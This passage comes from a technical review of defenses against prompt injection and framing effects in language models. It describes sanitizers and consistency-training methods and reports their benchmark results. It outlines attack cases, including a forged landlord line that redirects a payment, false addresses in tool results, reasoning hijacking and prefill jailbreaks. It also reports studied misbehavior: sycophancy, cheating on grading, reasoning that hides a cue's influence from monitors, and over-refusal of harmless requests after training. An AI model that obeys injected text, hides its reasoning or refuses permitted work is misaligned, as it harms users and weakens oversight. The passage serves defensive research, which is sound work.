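In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely. The notice says the rent will go up by 100 next month, so the agent should change the scheduled payment. A sanitizer that keeps only facts can handle this because the notice happens to be phrased as a fact. If the landlord had written "Please increase your payment by 100", a sanitizer that removes every command would have deleted the instruction the user wanted the agent to follow.

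The relation ≡ therefore depends on the request. Two notices that differ only in a command are equivalent if the user asks when the rent is due, but not if the user asks the agent to do what the notice says. A sanitizer needs the request to distinguish these cases, so s(D) has to become s(D, U). The firewall and CausalArmor already provide the request to their sanitizers. CommandSans ignores the request by design, but would probably keep the landlord's sentence because that sentence addresses the tenant.

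An attacker can also address the tenant, for example by forging a line in the notice that asks for payment to a different account. The line looks just like something a landlord might write, and the user has told the agent to obey the notice. Analyzing the wording won't reliably distinguish the forged line from a genuine one, because the relevant difference is who wrote them.

VIGIL derives its limits from the user's first request. Lin and colleagues concede that this may not suit open-ended tasks in which new goals emerge from what the agent reads.

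SPILLWAY lets the data influence what the agent does but restricts whom it can affect. Lim and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn, where many tasks send something to a recipient named only in a tool result. No attack redirected an action, and the agent completed 44.8% of tasks under attack. With ROPE, a rival defense in which a strong model decides for each request which sources may supply a recipient, the figure was 38.5%. SPILLWAY's restriction blocks some legitimate work. If a document names a new colleague who should join a channel, SPILLWAY won't add that person unless the user's own request names them, and its local model can't override this.

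### False facts and altered criteria

If somebody changed the time in Priya's email to 15:00, even a perfect sanitizer would pass the wrong time along, because the email contains no injected command. That would be correct by the definition of the canonical form, since the two emails state different facts and so aren't equivalent. Invariance to commands therefore doesn't protect against this kind of change.

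Yu and colleagues give an example in which the attack costs the user money. A user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor, and a tool result contains a false email address for him. The agent calls the right tool for the right purpose but sends the money to the attacker. Checking the format doesn't help, since the false address is correctly formatted. Yu and colleagues know of no comprehensive benchmark for such attacks, and their own results don't cover them.

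Code has the same problem. On BIPIA's programming questions, Das and colleagues found that CommandSans removed the malicious instruction but left the malicious code next to it. They also invited experts to attack an email agent protected by CommandSans. Only one of 360 submissions succeeded by avoiding explicit instructions to the AI and presenting its demand as a compliance rule. This suggests that such attacks are hard to write by hand, but the evidence is limited because the experts could also try other methods and the agent had only three tools.

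SPILLWAY addresses part of this problem, since it gives an address in an identity field precedence over one in free text and removes claims about changed account numbers. But its guarantee covers only destinations, so the destination check won't catch false information that goes to the right person or into the agent's answer to the user.

An attacker can also use reasoning hijacking, which leaves the facts alone but changes how the agent weighs them. Suppose a user wants the best-reviewed hotel under a certain price, and one hotel's page says that reviews more than a month old don't count towards a rating. The agent still pursues the user's goal, but it applies a rule the user never agreed to and may book a worse hotel. The page gives no instructions, and to a sanitizer the rule looks like another fact about how ratings work.

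A program can check the agent's choice if it can compute the user's criterion. For requests such as "the cheapest", SPILLWAY blocks an irreversible action if the chosen item isn't the cheapest in the tool's own listing. "Best-reviewed" could work the same way if the listing contains the ratings and the user has said which reviews count. A program can't compute "a nice hotel near the station" this way, so the agent has to get its idea of a nice hotel from something other than the request.

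## Training a model to answer the same under different framings

The rewriters and sanitizers described so far run on every prompt or document. Consistency training instead happens once, before the model is used. Developers adjust the model's weights until it treats a wrapped prompt as it treats the clean prompt. The clean prompt is a plain request, and the wrapped prompt is the same request with jailbreak text or a cue added. A cue is framing that points toward one answer without giving evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B".

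Let f be the original model, f′ the trained model and c(x) the canonical form of a prompt x. The aim is f′(x) = f(c(x)), so that the trained model answers any prompt as the original model would answer its canonical form. The training data are much easier to make than a rewriter, because developers can start with canonical prompts and add framing, whereas a rewriter has to remove it. As with the classifiers trained on rotated photographs, training does not guarantee consistent answers, and a new kind of framing may still change them.

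### Training on the model's own clean answers

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024 as a remedy for sycophancy and similar biases. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a clean prompt, such as "Does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level?" Suppose it answers, "Yes, because the air pressure is lower."
2. A program adds a cue to the prompt, such as "I'm fairly sure it boils at the same temperature everywhere."
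3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give the answer from step 1, word for word, to the wrapped prompt.

If x̃ is the wrapped prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer from step 1, training minimizes

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives each token. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4 after the wrapped prompt, that token adds 0.92 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers its share to 0.11.

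Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) always takes its target answers from the current model, so nobody has to write them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* shows that reusing old answers instead can make a model less accurate. After Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, was fine-tuned on sycophancy examples answered by the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, its accuracy was 89.1%.

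### Matching activations

The same researchers introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the model's internal states. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to a list of numbers called the residual stream. ACT trains the model to produce the same numbers, called activations, for the wrapped prompt as for the clean one.

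To check that this would help, they first ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a wrapped prompt and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in only one layer gave 65%. A service can't do this with real prompts because it doesn't have their clean versions, but training can make the model produce similar activations by itself.

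The ACT loss is

L = average over t and l of ‖h(x̃, t, l) − sg(h₀(x, t, l))‖²

Here h(x̃, t, l) is the trained model's activation at token t and layer l for the wrapped prompt, and h₀(x, t, l) is the original model's activation for the clean prompt. If an activation had only two numbers, (0.9, 0.2) for the wrapped prompt and (0.1, 0.8) for the clean one, the squared distance would be 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", marks the clean activation as a constant, so training can only move the wrapped activations toward the clean ones. Without it, training could also lower the loss by making the model treat clean prompts like wrapped ones.

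The average covers only the longest ending that the two prompts share. If the cue comes before the question, for example, the shared ending is the question. The loss compares matching tokens, and the cue's tokens have no match in the clean prompt. Tokens before the cue would add little, because the model reads from left to right, so the cue can't affect them. The researchers tried training on all positions, but the model's behavior became erratic. Using only the shared ending makes ACT weaker against jailbreaks that add text at the end, where the shared ending may shrink to the few tokens that close every prompt.

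### What BCT and ACT did to Gemini

For jailbreaks, the researchers wrapped harmful requests in role-plays, added text before or after them, or hid them in lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the original request but answered the altered version, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, and XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless ones that resemble them.

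| Treatment | ClearHarm, attack success | WildguardTest, attack success | Mean | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 57.5% | 89.5% | 98.1% | 93.8% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 38.1% | 81.4% | 95.2% | 88.3% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 12.6% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
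| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 83.7% | 63.8% | 73.8% |

BCT stopped nine out of ten previously successful attacks, but it also raised the share of harmless look-alikes that Gemini refused from 6.2% to 24.5%. ACT raised that share by only 5.5 percentage points but left two thirds of the attacks working. Combining the two gave about the same result as BCT alone. Preference training, which also pushes the model away from its current answer to the wrapped prompt, did no better than BCT.

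The fourth row fits poorly with the theory that fresh answers are best. Training on answers from the previous Gemini model stopped most attacks and increased unwanted refusals by less than half as much as BCT did. Old answers may do serious harm only when they come from a much weaker model.

The filter on the training data probably explains much of BCT's tendency to make models refuse harmless requests. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly, so every target answer was a refusal. A model can learn to reproduce those answers by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside. Gemini's drop from 98.1% to 73.1% on WildJailbreak fits this explanation, because those requests are harmless but written in a suspicious style. Refusing them because of their style is also a failure of invariance. Adding harmless requests in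 the same wrappers, with ordinary answers as targets, should help. The researchers expected this too, but left such data out to compare the methods in isolation. They also chose each model by the harmonic mean of its safety and helpfulness, and some other BCT runs were less safe but refused less.

On four open Gemma models, BCT lowered the answer rate for look-alikes by only 3 to 5 percentage points on average. It cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from between 54.4% and 88.8% to between 2.1% and 33.7%. ACT worked much better on the two Gemma 2 models, with attack success rates of 13.5% and 16.9%, than on the newer Gemma 3 models, with rates of 56.3% and 72.4%.

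The refusal figures are rough. XSTest had 86 questions and WildJailbreak 105, so ACT's eight-point drop on XSTest is seven questions. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and in a check of difficult cases the researchers agreed with its refusal labels 79% of the time. The tests also measured only whether the model refused, so they would miss answers that got worse in other ways.

In the wrapped prompts used to train against sycophancy, the user favored a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The next table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion on MMLU.

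| Model | No training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The two methods did about equally well on the open models. Gemini had less room to improve. ACT hardly changed Gemini's sycophancy and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 90.3% to 87.8%. On the other models, ordinary accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

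Gemini tended to refuse jailbreaks bluntly after BCT, whereas after ACT it explained more and sometimes stayed in the requested role while withholding the harmful information. This difference probably comes from what each method matches. BCT's target is the exact text of the answer to the clean prompt, so a model trained on the mountain-guide prompt would learn to drop the guide's voice, which the user may have wanted, along with any error that the role-play caused.

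### The later methods

Several methods published in 2026 keep the pairs of prompts but match something else.

| Method | What training matches | What it needs besides pairs of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | The words of the answer | Nothing |
| ACT | The activations after each layer | Access to the model's internals |
| MLP consistency | The activations inside part of each layer | Access to the model's internals |
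| Attention consistency | Which tokens the model draws on | Access to the model's internals |
| On-policy consistency training | Token probabilities along the model's own answers | New answers throughout training |
| Rate matching | How often a chosen behavior occurs | Many answers per prompt and a way to detect the behavior |
| CoIPO | Token probabilities along the correct answer | Correct answers |

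### Matching attention and MLP states

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention collects information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) introduced a consistency training method for each part.

Attention consistency compares the model's attention on the clean prompt with its attention on the framed prompt. Each attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the tokens available to it. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ more. If adding the user's "I think it's B" shifts a head's weight from the question to option B, training on this loss moves the weights back toward those for the clean prompt.

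MLP consistency compares the direction of the two prompts' activations inside the MLP, using 1 minus their cosine similarity. It freezes the MLP's weights, so training can change only the information that attention delivers. Both methods match all the text that the two prompts share, wherever it appears, while ACT uses only the ending.

Gautam and colleagues measured how much more often five open models chose a wrong answer when a cue suggested it. On types of cue that the models had not seen in training, attention consistency left 1.9% of the original effect and MLP consistency left 19%, both much less than BCT left. ACT did best on another sycophancy test, where it left 3%. For jailbreaks, attention consistency gave the largest improvement, but the difference from ACT was within the margin of error.

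The internal methods failed when the manipulation was not a wrapper around a request. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's own answer. BCT reduced the success rate of these attacks to 0%, but the other three methods had almost nothing to train on, presumably because the clean and attacked versions are identical up to the start of the answer, so their activations already match. In another test, a user repeatedly rejected the model's answers, which makes Gemma models produce text that resembles distress. BCT almost eliminated this, while the internal methods made it worse. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend internal matching for wrappers around a request, and BCT for problems that develop during an answer or a conversation.

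BCT also did well against prompts that list harmless biographical facts to make the model adopt a historical figure's identity. Training on facts about one person stopped the model from adopting the identities of 43 others. MLP consistency had the same effect but made the model's ordinary answers worse.

Training a model against one kind of framing can make it more or less resistant to another. Using BCT against jailbreaks on Gemma 3 27B reduced sycophancy by more than half, although the training contained no sycophancy examples. But training the model to stay calm under rejection raised the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 49% to 87%. The suggested explanation is that the model had learned to keep engaging with the user under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

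One of their results conflicts with the earlier ones. After BCT against jailbreaks, the attack success rate against Gemma 3 27B on ClearHarm was 51%, up slightly from 49%. In the 2025 tests, BCT had cut the rate on the same model from 76.4% to 11.0%. The two groups used different jailbreaks and training settings, and Gautam and colleagues don't discuss the conflicting results. The conflict is a reason not to assume that another developer would get Gemini's figures.

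### Correcting the model on its own answers

BCT trains the model on answers it gave to clean prompts. In use, however, the model continues from whatever it has written so far, and BCT gives it no practice in recovering if it starts by agreeing with the user. Han and colleagues address this with on-policy consistency training, in which the model answers the wrapped prompt throughout training and gets corrections on what it writes.

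A frozen copy of the original model acts as a teacher. It sees the clean prompt x and computes how probable each token of the answer would have been. For token yₜ, the training signal is

δₜ = log π(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the model in training and π₀ the teacher. Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.6 after the user suggests B, but the teacher, which sees no suggestion, gives it 0.1. Then δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes "B" less likely. For a token that the teacher finds more probable than the model does, δ is negative and training makes the token more likely. Averaged over the model's own answers, these differences give the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

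Across three open models, the method lowered the rate at which the model adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT lowered it to 11.2%. The part of that rate caused by the cue, excluding answers that would have been wrong anyway, fell by 76% to 85% with the method and by 36% to 72% with BCT.

Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to build a separate attacker for each defended model. The attacker succeeded 97% of the time against undefended models and about 1% of the time or less against on-policy training. The paper's figures for BCT are inconsistent. The results section reports attack success rates of 12% and 4% on two Qwen models and 5% on average, the abstract implies 13%, and the introduction gives 87%. The last figure looks like a mistake, because the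 abstract gives 87% as BCT's rate of successful defense. On-policy training does better than BCT by any of these figures, but its advantage may be as small as a few percentage points. The attacker also trained for only a fixed number of rounds, so one trained for longer might succeed more often.

The larger advantage of on-policy training may be that it better preserves general ability. BCT against jailbreaks reduced gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. BCT against sycophancy lowered the same model's scores by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training against sycophancy lowered them by about 7 points or less. The 2025 study and Gautam and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability from BCT, so the damage probably depends on the model and the training settings. Developers should therefore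 test general ability after training. On-policy training also takes more computation, since the model writes new answers and the teacher scores them at every step.

The same procedure can teach a model to add safety information that a prompt leaves out. Han and colleagues gave the teacher a prompt containing a safety fact, for example that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and gave the model only a parent's request for a recipe. The teacher's more complete prompt served as the standard version. The three trained models mentioned relevant dangers more often, including in subject areas absent from the training data, but one also began to refuse some harmless requests.

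### Matching how often the model follows a cue

Another side effect of matching whole answers is that BCT teaches the model to leave the cue out of its answer and written reasoning, even when the cue still influences the answer. This happens because the model learns to match answers to clean prompts, which contain no cue to mention. The omission matters because people and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer.

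Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They measured how often the model mentioned anything related to the cue, using only questions where adding the cue had switched its answer to the cued option. BCT substantially lowered this rate, including for types of cue that were not in the training data. A control model trained only on clean prompts mentioned cues about as often as before, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

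Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning and rewards only the final choice. The model answers each prompt N times. Let T be 1 if an answer picks the cued option and 0 if it doesn't, p the share of answers to the wrapped prompt with T = 1, and q the same share for the clean prompt. Each answer to the wrapped prompt earns the reward

r = −(p − q)(T − p)

Suppose the model picks the cued option in p = 40% of its answers to the wrapped prompt and q = 5% of its answers to the clean one. An answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14, so training makes answers that follow the cue rarer. As p approaches q, the rewards shrink to zero. Only the chosen option affects the reward, so the model can mention the cue or speak as a mountain guide without changing its reward.

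Both methods reduced cue following on the type of cue used in training, BCT more than rate matching. On five other types, the two methods did equally well on Llama. On gpt-oss-20b, only rate matching lowered average cue following across those types, because BCT made the model much more likely to defend a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. Rate matching did not significantly reduce how often either model mentioned the new types of cue, but gpt-oss-20b did mention the training cue less often. Rewarding only the final choice therefore doesn't completely prevent a drop in how often a model mentions cues.

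Rate matching worked with 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. But those 64 questions required 16,384 sampled answers, 128 for each version of each question. Rate matching also doesn't need a clean prompt. If every version of a question contains some framing, training can pull the rates for all versions toward their average, though Imran and colleagues did not test this. Their test questions were so hard that both models got most of them wrong even without a cue, and a model that is guessing may respond to cues differently from one that knows the answer.

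These methods don't teach a model to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared BCT, ACT, attention consistency and rate matching in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They found that correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones, and that the protection usually weakened when the cue moved to a different place in the prompt.

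### Training on prompts with typos and stray sentences

Framing also includes accidents such as spelling mistakes, odd word choices and irrelevant remarks, which don't point toward any answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, trained models to ignore these with a method called CoIPO. Each example has a clean prompt A, a noisy version A′, and a clean prompt B for a different task. Let P(A) be the model's probabilities for the tokens of A's correct answer when it reads prompt A, and define P(A′) and P(B) in the same way. The loss is

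L = KL(P(A′) ‖ P(A)) − KL(P(A′) ‖ P(B))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term pulls the noisy prompt toward its clean version, and the second pushes it away from the other task. The two terms resemble the first two conditions on a canonicalizer. With only the first, a model could reach zero loss by treating all prompts alike, like the rewriter that replaces everything with "hello". BCT avoids this problem in a different way, by training on real answers.

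The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, on five language tasks with four kinds of noise. For the smallest and largest sizes, the table compares CoIPO with ordinary fine-tuning on noisy prompts and correct answers.

| Model and training | Accuracy, clean prompts | Accuracy, noisy prompts | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 75.3% | 71.5% | 3.8 points |
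| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9% | 76.6% | 1.4 points |
| 7B, CoIPO | 83.9% | 83.3% | 0.5 points |
| 72B, none | 84.2% | 79.5% | 4.7 points |
| 72B, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2% | 84.0% | 0.2 points |
| 72B, CoIPO | 85.4% | 84.9% | 0.6 points |

On the smaller model, most of CoIPO's gain does not come from better handling of noise, since accuracy on clean prompts also rose by almost nine points. CoIPO trains with correct answers, so it can also teach the model the tasks. On the larger model, the gain is mostly robustness, but ordinary fine-tuning made the model nearly as robust. The evidence for training on noisy prompts is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular loss. The training also did little harm on other tasks. The 72B model improved on school mathematics and programming, while the 7B model improved on mathematics and got slightly worse at programming.

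### When the model already behaves badly on clean prompts

All of these methods except CoIPO use the model's own behavior on a reference prompt as the standard. If the original model fulfils 5% of plainly worded harmful requests, perfect BCT on an unfiltered set of such requests would bring its rate on jailbreaks to 5%, but the same training would teach a model that fulfils 95% of them to comply under every framing. A model that answers a question wrongly without a cue will also learn to give the same wrong answer with one. Paraphrase has the same limit, so it couldn't protect Alpaca.

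The 2025 study avoided the problem for jailbreaks by discarding every example in which the model did not refuse the clean prompt. Someone must decide what good behavior is to apply this filter, so the method needs more human judgment than the term "self-supervised" suggests.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that were already sycophantic. They first fine-tuned open models on arithmetic problems in which a user proposes the correct answer and the model confirms it. Many of the resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. They then applied ACT or BCT, pairing each message that proposed an answer with a plain request to solve a problem. ACT raised sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average, with increases in 13 of 20 runs, a count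 that could be due to chance.

They attribute the contrast with the 2025 results to the models' starting points. The 2025 models usually gave good answers to clean prompts, while the sycophantic models' answers often already contained the bad behavior. The sycophantic models may have learned to open with praise and agreement whatever the question, which would explain how an answer can be sycophantic when the user has expressed no opinion. Africa and Mani's description supports this, since they say the sycophantic answers follow a rigid template of validation and praise.

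Consistency training made some faults worse but reduced others. Africa and Mani also built models that cheat by exploiting how a task is graded, and models that give harmful advice on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples. ACT and BCT cut cheating by about 50 points and harmful advice by about 17. Africa and Mani suggest that these behaviors are brittle and vary with the prompt, so consistency training tends to remove them, whereas agreeing with the user works the same way across prompts.

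It is unclear how much this matters for a released chatbot. When Africa and Mani compared versions of Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models, which have had no training as assistants, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the versions trained to follow instructions. They advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to test for safety again afterwards. Another of their results supports retesting. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. Most of those runs used methods other than BCT and ACT, and ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so the consistency objective may not be the cause.

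## What is lost when framing is ignored

Ignoring framing is right only where the framing carries no information about the best answer. Where it does carry information, a defense can make answers worse even when it works as intended. Other problems, such as Gemini's refusals of harmless requests after BCT or the details that a paraphraser drops, come from poor implementation.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, write the aim as P(Y | X, B) = P(Y | X), where X is the question, B a cue and Y the model's answer. This means the cue should not change how likely the model is to give any particular answer. The aim is sensible if the equation also holds when Y stands for the correct answer, because the cue then adds no information about the correct answer beyond what the question provides. If it doesn't hold, a model that meets the aim discards evidence.

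### Framing that carries information

The sentence "I think the answer is B" is evidence for B if people who write it are right more often than chance, even though it gives no argument. A forecast is evidence in the same way to someone who can't read a weather map.

A nurse who mentions her job tells the model how technical its explanation can be and that her opinion about a dose deserves more weight than a stranger's, although an attacker can type the same words. A user's purpose can also change what a good answer contains. If a cook asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain and says she is making rice at 4,000 meters, she also needs to know that the rice will take longer.

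Distress also matters. Suppose a student writes that he hasn't slept for a week and can't cope, then asks for the last day to withdraw from a course. He should get the date and a response to his distress, but a rewriter instructed to remove emotion would pass on only the question about the date. Removing the framing from a role-play can also spoil the story, because the user may get a plain factual answer instead of the next part of the scene.

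In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) measured some of these losses in two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In most of their training examples, the system prompt told the model to please the user, and the user stated a wrong belief. One method they tested was essentially BCT, with the model's written reasoning included in the target answers.

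The method cut the share of questions on which the model affirmed something it knew to be false from 66.6% to 0.7% on QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% on the DeepSeek model, with almost no loss in mathematics or general knowledge. But the models also began to ignore harmless context. When asked to keep a secret, such as a surprise for a friend, each kept only 2 of 30, down from 27 and 28. QwQ followed 74.8% of ordinary system-prompt instructions, down from 94.2%, and the DeepSeek model followed 54.8%, down from 82.4%. Both models could still handle role-play, fiction and games. Tang and Khanna call the loss "context blindness" and attribute it to the target answers, which the model had written without seeing the context.

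To fix this, Tang and Khanna had each target answer begin its reasoning by noting the pressure and deciding not to be moved by it, and they added ordinary system-prompt tasks with the model's original answers to the training. The resulting models affirmed falsehoods just as rarely (1.0% and 2.5%), kept 28 and 25 secrets, and followed instructions about as well as before. Models trained without the ordinary tasks kept only 9 and 6 secrets. Tang and Khanna did not test how the models treat a distressed user, where ignoring context may do the most harm.

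### A user who is usually right

Suppose a model working alone answers 70% of yes-no questions correctly, and a user is right 80% of the time, independently of the model.

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 56% | 14% |
| Model wrong | 24% | 6% |

The user and the model disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens on 24% + 14% = 38% of the questions. In those cases, the user is right 0.24/0.38 = 63% of the time. A model that always adopted the user's answer would score 80%, compared with 70% for one that ignores the user, but it would fail a test for sycophancy.

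The model can do better still if it can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the other half, where it is only guessing, which again averages 70%. If it keeps its own answers on the first half and takes the user's on the second, it scores (90% + 80%)/2 = 85%. This requires selectivity, which means resisting misleading cues while still responding to correct or informative ones.

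The example assumes that users are honest. If a fraction *a* of the stated opinions are deliberately wrong, always following the user gives an accuracy of 0.8 × (1 − *a*), which falls below 70% once *a* exceeds one eighth. A hospital's internal assistant and a public chatbot therefore shouldn't give the same weight to the same words. Tests that use only wrong cues in effect set *a* to 1, so a model that ignores all users' opinions scores perfectly on them.

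### Correct and wrong cues under four training methods

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a direct test of whether consistency training produces selectivity. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with BCT, ACT, attention consistency and rate matching, using the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions each time. A suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", came before each question, and 239 of the suggestions were correct.

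All four methods protected the models against wrong suggestions. On questions that Gemma could answer alone, a wrong suggestion misled it 49.0% of the time before training and between 9.1% and 25.7% afterward. For Llama, the rate fell from 55.5% to between 4.2% and 35.0%. The protection carried over less well to five other types of cue, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation, and on average BCT gave Llama no protection against them.

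They then took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training, and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer.

| Model and method | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, attention consistency | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
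| Gemma, rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, attention consistency | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, rate matching | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

The original models followed correct suggestions only slightly more often than wrong ones, and training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount.

This is unsurprising, because each of the four losses is smallest when the model ignores the cue. The suggestions in the training data were also right only 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five options, so ignoring them was a good policy on that data. BCT's targets contradicted 144 of the 239 correct suggestions for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

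Taking correctness into account did not solve the problem. In one variant of BCT, Gupta and colleagues kept the correct targets, corrected the wrong ones where the suggestion was correct, and dropped the rest. This preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also more of the influence of wrong ones.

Before each experiment, the researchers recorded their predictions, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. They correctly predicted that every method would weaken correct cues in every run. They wrongly predicted that BCT would carry over best to new types of cue on Gemma, where rate matching did better. The predictions did not cover the comparison in the table, so it deserves a little less confidence than a planned test.

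### Where the protection fails

The protection also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. When the cue came before the question, as in training, the methods removed 72% to 97% of the influence of wrong suggestions. When it came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and attention consistency removed less than 10%. BCT removed 18% on Gemma but made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often than before training.

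Among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of the influence of those placed before the answer options and 17% of the influence of those placed after them. Late cues are stronger to begin with, but that doesn't explain this difference, because the cues compared had similar strength.

Rate matching on Llama was the exception and still removed 62% at the end of the prompt. On Gemma, the method removed only 10% at the end after a correction for the trained model's bias toward D. It had seemed to do fairly well before the correction because the trained Gemma answered D to about half of all questions, and a model that often answers D will seem unaffected by any suggestion of A, B or C.

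Placing the training cues at several positions made BCT work against cues at the end of the prompt on both models. On Llama, however, it halved the protection against cues at the start, and correct cues still lost influence.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads that earlier work had identified as carrying a cue's influence to the answer. When the trained models still followed a wrong cue, the researchers replaced the activity of these heads with its values from the same prompt without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The identified heads therefore still carried the cue's influence after training. ACT and attention consistency seem to act mainly in earlier layers, where they reduce what reaches these heads. That would help explain why a cue in an unfamiliar place, or of an unfamiliar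 type, still influences the answer.

Results from two small 2024 models can show that consistency training doesn't produce selectivity by itself, but not how much a large model would lose. BCT and rate matching were also designed for models that reason before answering, whereas these models had to answer with a single letter, which gave them no room to consider whether the user was likely to be right.

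Tang and Khanna's results suggest that size and reasoning don't remove the problem. After the BCT-like training, QwQ agreed with users' correct suggestions 76.3% of the time, down from 91.5%, and the DeepSeek model did so 50.0% of the time, down from 88.9%. Their remedy for context blindness raised these rates only slightly, to 77.0% and 52.8%.

Most of the loss came from questions the models couldn't answer alone. On these, the remedy reduced QwQ's acceptance of correct suggestions from 82% to 30% and of false ones from 58% to 4%. Tang and Khanna consider this change of policy acceptable because the model has no belief of its own on such questions. Whether users are better off depends on how often they are right. If they are right 80% of the time, QwQ's accuracy on these questions falls from about 66% to 24%, while the share of questions on which it endorses a user's mistake falls from about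 12% to 1%. That might be a good exchange for medical advice but probably not for trivia questions.

### When the user supplies evidence

A bare opinion is weak evidence, so losing some of that information may be tolerable, but ignoring a document is harder to excuse. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a model changes its answer. In unsupported yielding, the model gives up a correct answer because the user objects without offering anything new. In rational updating, it corrects a wrong answer after reading a note with relevant evidence.

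They fine-tuned four open models with three to eight billion parameters, either to resist pressure only or to resist pressure and accept evidence. The table gives the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Ideally, yielding falls and updating rises.

| Test | Resist only: yielding | Resist only: updating | Both: yielding | Both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
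| Facts about lesser-known subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra word problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

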